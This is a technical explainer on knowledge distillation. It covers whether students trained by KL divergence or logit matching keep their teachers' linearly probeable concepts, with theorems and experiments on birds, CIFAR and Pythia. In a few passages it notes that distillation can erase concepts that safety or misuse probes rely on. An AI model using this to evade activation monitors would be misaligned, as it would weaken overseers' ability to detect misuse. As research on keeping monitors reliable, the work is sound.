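The reported margins of error are mostly a percentage point or less, but they need some care because Nielsen and colleagues combined the results for the five teachers with a formula that shrinks the margin as the number of teachers grows and ignores differences between students of the same teacher. The KL student's lead of 1.4 points in species accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it is better than its teacher, especially as the teachers' own accuracy varied by about a point. The probe gap is too large for these problems to affect it. The canonical correlation is less settled, because the final version of the paper gives 0.417 for the KL student, while an earlier version gave 0.787 with the same probe accuracy.

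*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* uses the term "retention assumption" for the belief that a student that matches its teacher on the main metric has preserved the relevant capability. The KL student is a clear counterexample when that capability is support for a linear probe, because it had the highest species accuracy of these students and the lowest probe score.

### Equal accuracy without close imitation

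The KL student also had the highest KL divergence from the teacher of the three students, even though it was trained to minimize that divergence. Its divergence on test images was 0.645, about four times that of the L1 student. This means the KL student gave a label about half the probability the teacher gave it, on a geometric average weighted by the teacher's probabilities. On the same average, the L1 student gave a label 86% of the teacher's probability.

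So the experiment shows a student that matches its teacher's accuracy, imitates the teacher rather loosely and probes poorly, not one that probes poorly despite being close to its teacher in KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues prove that networks can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence without being close to linear transformations of each other, but the bird students are not an example of this. The paper's metrics also don't include how often teacher and student rank the same species first. Two networks with accuracies of 91.5% and 92.9% could agree on anything from 84% to 99% of images.

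It isn't obvious why the KL student did so badly on the measure it was trained to minimize. It had the teacher's architecture, so the teacher's weights would have brought all three losses to zero. Training may have failed to match the student to the teacher even on the training images, as Stanton and colleagues found with their image networks, or the student may have matched the teacher on those images but not on new ones. Results on test images alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

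The logit distances are a clue. A distance of 373, spread evenly over 33 labels, is an error of about 65 per logit, so at least one of the two networks must have logits in the tens. A logit 30 below the highest corresponds to a probability about ten trillion times smaller, so a student trained on KL divergence can get that logit badly wrong with little effect on its loss.

Nielsen and colleagues defined their KL student's loss using the teacher's ordinary probabilities, whereas the standard recipe first softens them by raising the temperature. Because distillation at a high enough temperature approaches logit matching, a KL student trained that way could have ended up much closer to the L2 student. The 87-point gap may therefore not apply to students trained on softened outputs.

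### Students with two to ten dimensions

Nielsen and colleagues also varied the width of the student's embedding from 2 to 10 dimensions while keeping the teacher's at 10. They used a single teacher and five students for each setting. The KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions, while the L1 and L2 students needed six or more. Matching the logits seems to make a narrow student use dimensions for structure that isn't needed to classify the species.

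Widening the embedding raised probe accuracy considerably for L1 and L2 students but hardly at all for KL students. A ten-dimensional KL student has seven more dimensions than it needs to match the teacher on species, so a lack of space can't be why the feature is missing from the widest KL students.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared each student with the part of the teacher's embedding that it most resembled. The L1 and L2 students had near-perfect canonical correlations at every width, while the correlation for KL students fell as they became wider. This is evidence against a simple capacity explanation, although the comparison used only one teacher and at most ten dimensions, far below the hundreds or thousands in most deployed networks.

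### The synthetic task and CIFAR-100

The same pattern of equal accuracy and different embeddings appears in a much simpler task. Nielsen and colleagues generated points in a plane from seven classes, arranged along spiral arms so that straight lines cannot separate them. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units each and a two-dimensional embedding. Teachers and all kinds of student classified 99.9% of the test points correctly, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.580 for KL students and 0.999 for the other two kinds of student.

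The embeddings have only two dimensions, so the difference is visible on a plot. In the teacher shown in the paper, the points of class 1 lie next to those of classes 6 and 2. The L1 student has a similar arrangement, but in the KL student class 1 has other neighbours. This does not affect classification, because every class still has its own region, but it could matter a great deal for a probe. For a concept covering classes 1 and 6, one straight line might separate them from the rest in the teacher's embedding, while other classes could lie between them in the KL student's. Nielsen and colleagues did not test any such concept, so the synthetic task shows that the embeddings differ but does not itself demonstrate a gap in probe accuracy.

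The CIFAR-100 experiment used deeper networks and real photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the students were smaller ResNet-18s, all with 50-dimensional embeddings. The students did not match the teacher, which classified 54.0% of test images correctly, compared with 48.0% for the KL student, 49.2% for the L1 student and 49.3% for the L2 student. Because of this gap, and because there were again no concept probes, the experiment can't support the claim that a student may equal its teacher and still probe poorly.

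CIFAR-100 is still informative about the losses because it is the only dataset on which the KL student had the lowest KL divergence from the teacher, though only slightly (1.29, against 1.33 for the L1 student and 1.32 for the L2 student). Yet the KL student's canonical correlation with the teacher was only 0.515, compared with 0.767 for the L1 student and 0.763 for the L2 student. On birds and spirals, the KL student's embedding might be unusual simply because that student was a worse copy of the teacher by every measure. That explanation fails on CIFAR-100, although a divergence of 1.29 is so large that none of the three students is a faithful copy.

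### A teacher with labels its student never saw

Nielsen and colleagues trained the teacher directly on the feature labels, so its 92% score does not show that a network learns to encode the features by learning to classify species. The students were not trained on those labels, and encoding the features would have been of little use for classifying species, because SUB pairs each species with many different ones. A good species classifier should recognise a blue jay whatever the colour of its crown, and may well discard the colour.

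The published results also lack the comparison described in the previous section, a network of the student's size trained only on the species labels. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the KL loss made the feature harder to decode or the student failed to acquire the extra feature its teacher had been given.

In practice, people often probe for concepts that the teacher learned because they help with its task. Encoding those concepts also helps a student learn the same task, whatever the distillation loss, so SUB probably exaggerates the gap for them. It may be a better guide to concepts that the teacher acquired from other training and that hardly affect its most likely outputs. A safety-relevant concept could be of either kind.

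The feature could pass from the teacher to the L1 and L2 students without any feature labels, because the teacher's 33 logits are all weighted sums of the same 10 embedding coordinates. A student that reproduces the logits closely enough must reproduce those coordinates up to a linear transformation. Even so, these students lost 18 to 20 points of probe accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues prove a limit on how much linear concept information a student can lose at a given logit distance from its teacher, but these students' distance was still well above zero.

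### Where the feature may have survived

In the bird experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained and distilled a small network, with about 800,000 weights, that took its input from a much larger one, DINOv2. They processed all the images with DINOv2 before training began, so its weights stayed fixed and every teacher and student received identical features.

The DINOv2 features that the student receives must therefore contain the concept. The teacher's layers, followed by a linear probe on the embedding, amount to a non-linear probe on those features, and this probe recovers the altered feature on 92% of images. Anyone who deployed DINOv2 followed by the KL student could attach the same kind of probe to the DINOv2 output and expect about the same accuracy. It is unknown whether a purely linear probe would do as well there.

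The concept stopped being linearly decodable somewhere between the student's 768 inputs and its 10-dimensional embedding. It may still be decodable in the student's hidden layer, which has 1,024 units, more than the input. Nielsen and colleagues studied only the embedding because their theory applies there. Their result therefore concerns the final step of a short computation and provides little evidence about the middle layers of a deep student.

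The concept may also survive in the embedding in a form that no linear probe can use. Neither the main results nor the appendix on the experiments includes a non-linear probe. A plot of the KL student's embedding shows images with different features thoroughly mixed, but the plot uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the linear projection that best separates the groups and so would miss a curved arrangement, just as the probe does.

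Work on other networks shows that a linear probe can miss some of the information a network encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe that uses a radial basis function, which lets it follow curved structure. In several languages, this probe recovered the grammar of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

A researcher could check the bird students with little computation by fitting a small non-linear network to the same 10-dimensional embeddings and scoring it on the same test images. If it reached, say, 60%, the KL student would have kept much of the information in a non-linear form. If it stayed near 5% even with plenty of training data, the embedding would probably contain little usable information about the feature beyond the species. Both remain possible, so the 5.5% is evidence that the information is no longer linearly accessible,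 but only weak evidence that it was lost.

### Replications and related results

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the bird experiment, though Nielsen and colleagues have published their code. Their theory covers language models, but they did not test one. Related work in other settings supports parts of the result, but usually does not show both equal task accuracy and a large probe gap.

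The closest precedent, *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (2021), compares the same two kinds of loss and reports that matching logits by squared error gave better students than the KL loss across various teacher–student pairs. It also reports that KL training tended to spread out the embedding's activations, while squared error shrank them along with the teacher's. This makes it more plausible that the choice of loss, and not some peculiarity of SUB, caused the different embeddings. But a linear probe can undo a uniform stretch, so a difference in the size of the activations does not by itself show a difference in their linear structure.

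For language, Haskins and Adams found a smaller gap when they probed GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2 for the next numeral in a sequence. Probe accuracy peaked at 94.3% in the teacher's layer 9 and at 77.6% in the student's layer 4. The next numeral is also the answer the models are supposed to produce, so the 17-point gap may partly reflect the student being worse at the task. A probe for the previous numeral, fitted to the output of single attention heads (components that move information between words), peaked at only 18.2% in the teacher and 16.9% in the student. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), probe accuracy for six other text concepts changed by an average of only 1.27 points in a student with 128 dimensions.

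Speech networks offer a looser parallel. Researchers commonly judge HuBERT, a speech network trained without transcripts, by how well small models perform when given its activations as input. *DiceHuBERT* (2025) identifies four tasks on which distilled versions fall well short of the original: recognising phonemes, transcribing speech, identifying speakers and verifying speakers' identities. A student trained with HuBERT's own learning objective improved on the best earlier students by 21% in relative terms for transcription and 14% for phonemes, but only 0.7% for identifying speakers. As with the birds, the training objective affected how well other models performed using the student's activations. But these students had no main task on which they matched their teacher, and some of the small models are more powerful than a linear probe.

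Training a student to copy the teacher's activations instead of its outputs can fail too, as a study of encrypted internet traffic shows. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the teacher's embedding was better than its logits for detecting kinds of traffic absent from its training. The embedding's AUROC was 0.073 higher than that of a student trained without a teacher. One set of students learned to reproduce how similar the teacher's activations were for each pair of inputs. Their gain was indistinguishable from zero with one detector and 0.018 with another. Students that copied the same teacher's outputs acquired substantially more of the teacher's advantage. The paper's explanation is that a student can closely reproduce the similarities between inputs and still place the classes in different positions, and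 the detector depends on those positions.

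## Why can a student copy the outputs without the linear structure?

If a student's probabilities matched its teacher's exactly for every input and label, then under a fairly mild condition a linear probe could do equally well on both embeddings. In practice, distillation only brings the probabilities close. Even when the KL divergence between them is tiny, the student's embedding can be arranged very differently from the teacher's.

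### Identical outputs give identical probe scores

The exact case rests on a theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), which Nielsen and colleagues restate. Write $f_t$ and $g_t$ for the teacher's embedding and unembedding, and $f_s$ and $g_s$ for the student's. Suppose both embeddings have $m$ dimensions. The teacher must satisfy a condition called diversity, which has two parts. Its embeddings, taken over all inputs, must span all $m$ dimensions, and so must the differences between its unembeddings, $g_t(y) - g_t(y_0)$, where $y_0$ is some fixed label. The network therefore needs at least $m+1$ labels. If the student then gives the same probabilities as the teacher on every input, there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that

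$$f_t(x) = A f_s(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The proof uses the ratio of two labels' probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, so its logarithm is $f(x)^\top (g(y) - g(y_0))$. The teacher and student give the same probabilities, so this number is the same for both. We choose $m$ labels whose differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent in the teacher, and make those differences the columns of a square matrix $L_t$. The matrix $L_s$ holds the student's differences for the same labels. Then $L_t^\top f_t(x) = L_s^\top f_s(x)$, and multiplying by the inverse of $L_t^\top$ gives $f_t(x) = A f_s(x)$, where $A = (L_t^\top)^{-1} L_s^\top$. This matrix must be invertible, because otherwise the teacher's embeddings could not span all $m$ dimensions.

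The same $A$ works for every input, so any probe on the teacher carries over to the student. If the teacher's probe has weights $w$ and constant $b$, then

$$w^\top f_t(x) + b = w^\top A f_s(x) + b = (A^\top w)^\top f_s(x) + b$$

A probe with weights $A^\top w$ on the student therefore gives every input the score that the original probe gives it on the teacher. Take the crest probe from the first section, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, which gave an image with activations $(1.2, 0.4)$ a score of 1.5. Suppose the student is related to this teacher by

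$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The student then maps the same image to $(0.4, 0.8)$. The transferred weights are $A^\top w = (2, 1.5)$, so the score is again $0.8 + 1.2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. A probe fitted to limited data from the student may still fail to recover these weights.

Without diversity, even identical outputs guarantee much less. For example, if an image network has ten classes and a 512-dimensional embedding, the differences between the ten unembeddings span at most nine dimensions. The embedding can therefore change in at least 503 other dimensions without affecting any probability. If the teacher stores crest colour in those dimensions, a student can copy its outputs perfectly without encoding the colour at all. Language models are less exposed to this problem at the output because they can have many more tokens than embedding dimensions, as GPT-2 does with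 its roughly 50,000 tokens.

### Disagreements that barely change the KL divergence

Suppose a teacher gives an image the probabilities 0.99999 for wren, 0.000009 for sparrow and 0.000001 for finch. A student agrees about the wren but swaps the other two. The wren contributes nothing to the KL divergence, which leaves

$$0.000009 \ln 9 + 0.000001 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.000008 \times 2.197 \approx 0.000018$$

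Two of the logits are wrong by $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$ each, in opposite directions, so the squared logit distance is $2 \times 2.197^2 \approx 9.7$, about 550,000 times the KL divergence. Correcting the swap would therefore barely reduce a student's KL loss, but it would greatly reduce a loss based on squared logit differences.

Raising the temperature makes the loss more sensitive to the swap. At $T = 4$ the three probabilities are about 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, and the divergence caused by the swap rises to 0.012. With the usual factor of $T^2$ the loss is 0.19, roughly 10,000 times its earlier value. As the temperature grows without limit, the loss approaches 1.6, which is the squared logit distance divided by twice the number of labels. So the temperature largely determines how much a student learns about the teacher's ordering of unlikely labels.

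### The same species, differently arranged

Errors on unlikely labels matter for probing because they can accompany a rearrangement of the whole embedding. The two-dimensional student from the first section placed species A at the top, B at the bottom, C on the right and D on the left. Its teacher could also be two-dimensional but place A at the top, B on the right, C at the bottom and D on the left. In both networks, every image lies at distance 1 from the centre, in the direction of its species' unembedding.

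Species A and B have crests. In the teacher they are neighbours, and a diagonal line separates them from C and D. In the student they are opposite each other, so no straight line separates them from C and D.

The two networks' outputs hardly differ if every unembedding has the same large length $\rho$. On any image, both networks give the right species a logit of $\rho$, its two neighbours a logit of 0 and the opposite species a logit of $-\rho$. They differ only in which wrong species is opposite the right one and which two are its neighbours.

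| Length of the unembeddings | Probability of the right species | KL divergence | Squared logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 200 |
| 15 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000046 | 450 |

The embeddings and the probe gap are the same in every row. Because both networks satisfy the diversity condition, the gap would be impossible if their outputs were equal, but it can remain however close the outputs get without being equal.

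Some concepts remain linearly separable in the student. Suppose A and D live in forests and B and C do not. In both networks, a bird is a forest bird if its vertical coordinate exceeds its horizontal one, so the same probe works on teacher and student. The student's embedding preserves one direction of the teacher's but not the other, so the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. A linear probe can therefore work as well on the student as on the teacher for one concept and fail on the student for another, so a single probe result is weak evidence about the rest of the embedding.

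*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) gives the general version of this construction. In the first network, the unembeddings have equal lengths but different directions, and each input's embedding is closest in angle to one of them. The second network permutes the unembeddings among the labels and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its label. Lengthening the unembeddings in both networks, while keeping the embeddings fixed, pushes the probability of each input's most likely label towards 1. The other labels' probabilities shrink exponentially, so the KL divergence between the networks goes to zero. With a suitable permutation, no linear transformation connects the two sets of embeddings. In a simulation, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical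 correlation between the two sets of embeddings never rose above 0.001.

The same paper proves that the problem also arises without distillation. If every training input has a single correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect cross-entropy loss and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

Ordinary training sometimes permutes clusters. The 2025 paper describes two networks with two-dimensional embeddings, trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was large, at about 1.1. The pair therefore shows that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently,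 but not that they can do so while producing nearly identical outputs.

### What a small logit distance guarantees

In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove that the logit distance does control how far the embeddings can drift apart. For two embeddings of $m$ dimensions, the mean canonical correlation satisfies

$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the variance of the teacher's logits along the direction in which they vary least, excluding directions in which they cannot vary at all. If the teacher uses one dimension only slightly, $\mu_m$ is small and a small logit error could erase that dimension. The bound can be loose. In the example of the four birds, with unembeddings of length 10, the squared logit distance is 200 and $\mu_2$ is 100, so the bound guarantees only a correlation of at least 0, while the true value is 0.5.

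A linear probe for a concept on the teacher can be converted into a linear probe on the student. The teacher's probe gives each value of the concept, such as each crest colour, a score that is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. Because the unembeddings span the embedding space, that score can also be written as a weighted sum of the teacher's logits $u_t(x)$. If the matrix $B$ holds these weights, the scores are $B^\top u_t(x)$ plus constants. Applying the same weights to the student's logits gives a linear probe on the student, because those logits are themselves weighted sums of the student's embedding coordinates.

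The two probes' scores differ by $B^\top (u_t(x) - u_s(x))$. The length of this vector is at most $\lVert B \rVert$, the largest factor by which $B^\top$ can stretch any vector, times the length of $u_t(x) - u_s(x)$. The KL divergence between two softmax outputs is never more than half the squared distance between their scores. Writing $q_t$ for the teacher probe's predictions and $q_s$ for those of a linear probe on the student, this gives

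$$\min_{q_s} \, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\Vert\, q_s)\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert B \rVert^2 \, d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$$

In stating the theorem, Nielsen and colleagues assume that the teacher's probe reproduces the concept's probabilities exactly. Real probes rarely do, but a researcher can treat the teacher probe's predictions as the concept. The theorem then limits how much worse the student's best probe can be at reproducing those predictions.

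Some concepts are safer than others because they need a smaller $B$. A concept along which the logits vary strongly needs only small weights, whereas one that barely affects the logits needs large weights, which magnify any error the student makes. In the bird experiment, the L1 student's logit distance of 34 makes the right-hand side $578\,\lVert B \rVert^2$. Guessing uniformly among 33 features gives a loss of at most $\ln 33 \approx 3.5$, so the guarantee is informative only if $\lVert B \rVert$ is below about 0.08. For the KL student, at a distance of 373, it would have to be below 0.007. The theorem is therefore compatible with the substantial drop in probe accuracy even in the students that matched logits, and it can't be used to predict a particular score.

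Nielsen and colleagues also found a weakness in the canonical correlation. It can equal 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings even when the two networks' outputs differ, because it allows a different linear transformation for each. They therefore define a stricter measure, which computes $A$ from the unembeddings and averages the squared distance between $f_t(x)$ and $A f_s(x)$ over all possible choices of labels. This measure is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero. On the birds, it was 3,100 for the KL students, 10.0 for the L1 students and 1.6 for the L2 students. Probes still did slightly better on the L1 students than on the L2 students, which is possible because a probe can use any linear relation between the embeddings, whether or not it can be computed from the unembeddings.

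### Why a small KL divergence guarantees so little

The two measures of closeness are not interchangeable. The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so matching the logits also matches the probabilities. The reverse holds only if no probability is too small. If both networks give every label a probability of at least $\tau$ on every input, with $\tau$ below one third, then

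$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\ln \tau)^2}{\tau} \, d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With $\tau = 0.001$ and a KL divergence of 0.001, the right-hand side is about 191, which is useless as a guarantee. With four labels or fewer, the limit on the probabilities already rules out any value above that, whatever the KL divergence.

The bound is weaker for large vocabularies. With 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00002, and it reaches that value only when the network gives every token the same probability. Even then, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 for the bound to limit the squared logit distance to 1.

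A better proof could not remove the factor of $1/\tau$ from the bound. If one network gives a rare label the probability $2\tau$ and another gives it $\tau$, the squared difference between the log-probabilities is at least $(\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.48$ however small $\tau$ is, but the KL divergence is at most $2\tau \ln 2$, which goes to zero as $\tau$ does. Nielsen and colleagues show that the factor remains when the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence replaces the KL divergence, so measuring the divergence in both directions does not solve the problem.

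### Where the theory applies

All these results concern the embedding. Identical outputs don't guarantee that earlier layers have the same linear structure. A network could scramble its activations at one layer and unscramble them at the next without changing any output, and a linear probe on the scrambled activations would fail. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. This matters because many probes, including the misuse probes for Gemini, use activations from a layer near the middle of the model.

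Many image classifiers do not meet the requirement of having more labels than dimensions, although the bird experiment did, with 33 species and 10 dimensions. Most of the results also assume that the teacher and student have embeddings of equal width, which is often not true when the student is built to be small.

One of the 2026 theorems does cover unequal widths. Let $\mu_1 \ge \dots \ge \mu_m$ be the variances of the teacher's logits (strictly, their mean squares) along their $m$ main directions, and let $\rho_i$ be the canonical correlations between the two sets of unembeddings, in decreasing order. Then

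$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (1 - \rho_i^2)\,\mu_i \le d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$$

where $\rho_i = 0$ for every dimension the student lacks. A similar bound holds for the embeddings. It follows that a student with 6 dimensions and a teacher with 10 must differ by at least $\mu_7 + \mu_8 + \mu_9 + \mu_{10}$ in squared logit distance. The closest possible student keeps the six directions in which the teacher's logits vary most. A concept that depends on the other four is likely to suffer, even with perfect training on the logits.

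Language models usually have more labels than dimensions, but Nielsen and colleagues did not test any language models. They also leave open how a logit loss would affect the training of a large student.

### Is matching the logits the remedy?

Nielsen and colleagues recommend matching the logits to anyone who wants to preserve the teacher's linear structure, and in their bird experiment this restored most of the teacher's probe accuracy. A developer with the teacher's full probabilities doesn't need its internal activations, because subtracting the average log-probability from each label's log-probability gives the centred logits exactly. But a service that returns only the few most likely labels leaves out the probabilities of the others, which matter most here.

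The main drawback of matching logits is noise. If 50 of a language model's 50,000 tokens are plausible at some point in a text, the other 49,950 supply 99.9% of the terms in the squared-error loss. The teacher's training probably did little to make those logits meaningful, because cross-entropy loss barely penalises errors on improbable labels. Hinton and colleagues raised the same concern about very negative logits. A student that copies them closely may use its limited capacity to reproduce noise. Consistent with this, narrow students in the bird experiment needed more dimensions to match the teacher's accuracy when they learned from logits.

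The noisy logits of unlikely labels carry information that a probe can use, because they reveal directions in the embedding that the likely labels may reveal little about. Whether the student should copy them depends on its purpose. If the developer knows that the teacher encodes a concept worth monitoring, it seems reasonable to accept the noise. If only the top answer matters, the KL loss avoids fitting noise for no benefit. A higher temperature is a possible compromise.

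A developer with access to the teacher's activations can also train the student to match them directly. The usual method learns a linear projection from the student's activations to the teacher's and minimises the remaining difference. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, criticise this method because the loss can reach zero without preserving angles and lengths. They prefer the Procrustes distance, which permits only rotations and reflections and is zero exactly when all inner products agree. The usual method is still enough for a linear probe, because if a linear projection turns the student's activations into the teacher's, the teacher's probe carries over to the student just as it does with the matrix $A$.

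Bhattarai and colleagues' objection to centred kernel alignment is more serious for probing. A teacher's activation vectors might point in two opposite directions, apart from small deviations at right angles to these. A student without the deviations can still score almost perfectly on this measure. If the deviations encode a concept, a probe can find it in the teacher but not in the student. Bhattarai and colleagues report that their own loss functions improve task performance by up to two percentage points on BERT and OPT language models, but task performance is a poor guide to probe accuracy.

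Other methods keep the KL loss and add a term for internal structure. *Logit Distillation on Manifolds* (2026) aligns the subspaces that the hidden activations occupy. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) combines output matching, which it describes as transferring capability, with a term for the relations between inputs. Matching these relations may not be enough for every purpose, as the encrypted-traffic students in the previous section showed. Both papers use "logit distillation" to mean the KL loss on softened probabilities, not the squared logit difference.

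### Why separately trained networks often look alike

The KL divergence guarantees little about linear similarity, yet networks trained with the closely related cross-entropy loss are often linearly similar. These facts are compatible because the theorem shows only that dissimilar pairs exist. Its proof constructs such pairs directly and does not imply that training usually produces them.

The data probably determine part of how a network arranges classes in its embedding. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the automobile and truck clusters were neighbours after every retraining, although the clusters around them changed places. The two classes look alike, and a network can separate them without placing them at opposite ends of its embedding. Nielsen and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' finding that networks resemble each other more when their datasets and tasks overlap, as a student's and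 teacher's usually do.

Network size seems to matter too. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* trained networks from twenty random initializations to classify points in a plane by their angle. The hidden layers ranged from 16 to 256 units wide, while the embedding stayed at two dimensions. Wider networks learned more similar embeddings, and the similarity varied less between pairs. The tasks had at most 18 labels, so the result is only suggestive for large models, but it fits an earlier observation by Roeder and colleagues that learned representations become closer to linearly equivalent as models and datasets grow.

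Training dynamics may also lead networks to similar solutions. Nielsen and colleagues cite research on the early phases of training, and work by Braun and colleagues in which making networks robust to noise in their weights aligned their representations more closely.

How similar two models appear depends partly on the measure. Huh and colleagues found limited convergence between models when they used standard linear measures, and more when they checked whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours. Two models can agree on nearest neighbours even if a feature is linearly decodable from only one of them. In the four-bird example, an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own species in both networks, but a linear probe can decode the crest only from the teacher.

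## When do students remain as linearly decodable as their teachers?

Students trained with the ordinary KL loss sometimes keep their teachers' linear structure. In the clearest example, linear probes for six properties of text worked about as well on a language model with an eighth of its teacher's width as they did on the teacher. In other experiments, probes were more accurate on students than on their teachers, or than on networks of the same design trained on labels. These cases differ from the bird experiment in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

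### Six concepts in a narrow language model

The teacher in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* was Pythia-410M, an openly available language model with 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional activation vectors. Its five students had 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, and all kept the teacher's depth and vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They learned by minimising the KL divergence at a temperature of 2. The narrowest student had about 18 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the teacher.

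Each probe classified texts by a yes/no property, such as whether the text was in French. For each concept, the experiment used 2,000 texts with the property and 2,000 without it, all from The Pile, a large public text collection. It averaged the layer-12 activations over all the tokens in each text to get one vector per text, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the vectors and tested it on the other 800. The table gives the percentage accuracies for the teacher and the three students probed.

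| Concept | Teacher | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in French | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Is a legal text | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Is a medical text | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| Is about sports | 96.5 | 94.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Contains code | 84.0 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Is a question | 74.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.1 |

The mean absolute change in the narrowest student was 1.27 percentage points, but the gains and losses cancel out, so both networks average 91.6% over the six concepts. Chance is a simpler explanation for these changes than the paper's suggestion that the student moved capacity from sports to code. An accuracy of 84% on 800 texts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 2.4-point drop for sports is slightly less than two standard errors.

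However, the narrow student reproduced the teacher's outputs much less accurately, with a KL divergence that levelled off at 1.32 per token, compared with 0.59 for the widest student. So a low KL divergence isn't necessary for these concepts to stay decodable, and in theory it isn't sufficient either.

The study has no untrained student and no student trained on the text alone, so we can't tell how much of the probe accuracy came from distillation. French and English texts contain different words, so even if every word had a random vector, a linear probe could probably distinguish the two languages from the average vector of each text.

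### Superposition and the loss floor

The paper attributes the poorer copies to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the activation space that corresponds to some property of the input. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, the activation vector has a dot product of 1 with the first direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so a threshold at zero identifies the active feature. If all three are active at once, the vectors cancel and nothing can be recovered, so the arrangement works as long as this rarely happens.

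How many features fit therefore depends on their sparsity $\alpha$, the share of the time that a typical feature is inactive. The paper borrows a formula from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, for the number of features per dimension:

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The paper estimates the teacher's features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. At layer 12 they found 28,665 features with a sparsity of about 0.992. At that sparsity, each dimension has room for about 27 features, so a student with 128 dimensions can hold 3,446, or 12% of the total. If the student keeps the most important ones, the combined importance of the remaining 25,219 sets a minimum loss that training cannot remove.

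Coarse concepts could survive this loss of features because many features support each one. If 300 features tracked French and an average share of them (12%) survived, the student would still have 36, probably more than a probe needs. Losing a feature for one rare spelling might not affect the probe at all, but losing thousands of such features would make the student noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

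This account is plausible, but the paper directly measured only the survival of the coarse concepts. It did not probe the students for individual rare features, which it lists as a next step. Czufarow and Babin (2026) report a similar contrast in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, using a different method. They distilled a 152-layer image network into a 34-layer one and examined which parts of a picture drove its predictions. Distillation passed on the general location of these parts more readily than the pixel-level detail, which was worse after distillation than in an undistilled network in all five configurations. However, these measures concern attribution, and a linear probe might have given a different result.

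The evidence for the loss floor is mixed. In a toy model whose features were known in advance, the predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93, but the predictions were systematically too high. For the five language-model students, a multiple of the predicted floor plus a constant fitted the observed loss well ($R^2 = 0.993$), but a simple power law in the width fitted slightly better (0.998). Causes unrelated to width account for 0.62 of the loss in the first fit and only 0.13 in the second, so five students are too few to show how much of the loss comes from narrowness.

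The widest student had the same width and depth as the teacher, so the teacher's own weights should have given it a loss of almost zero. Its loss of 0.59 must therefore come largely from training, as with the image networks that Stanton and colleagues studied. The students trained on fewer than 500 million tokens, and training the narrowest one for a third longer lowered its loss by another 2.8%.

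### Students of untrained teachers

An older experiment shows that a student can become more linearly decodable than its teacher even when the teacher is untrained. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) used image networks with random weights as teachers. The students had the same architecture and were trained only to match the teachers' outputs. They received no labels and none of the altered image copies that are common in learning without labels.

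Sarnthein and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the image class from the activations of each network's main body, below its output layers. The table gives the probe accuracies in percent, with a probe on the raw pixels for comparison.

| Images | Network | Raw pixels | Untrained teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 39.0 | 35.5 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 52.0 |
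| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 26.6 |

Linear probes decoded the classes less accurately from the untrained teachers' representations than from the pixels, but more accurately from the students' representations. The improvement appeared in all 13 architectures tested on CIFAR-10, though it was only two to three points for vision transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about images.

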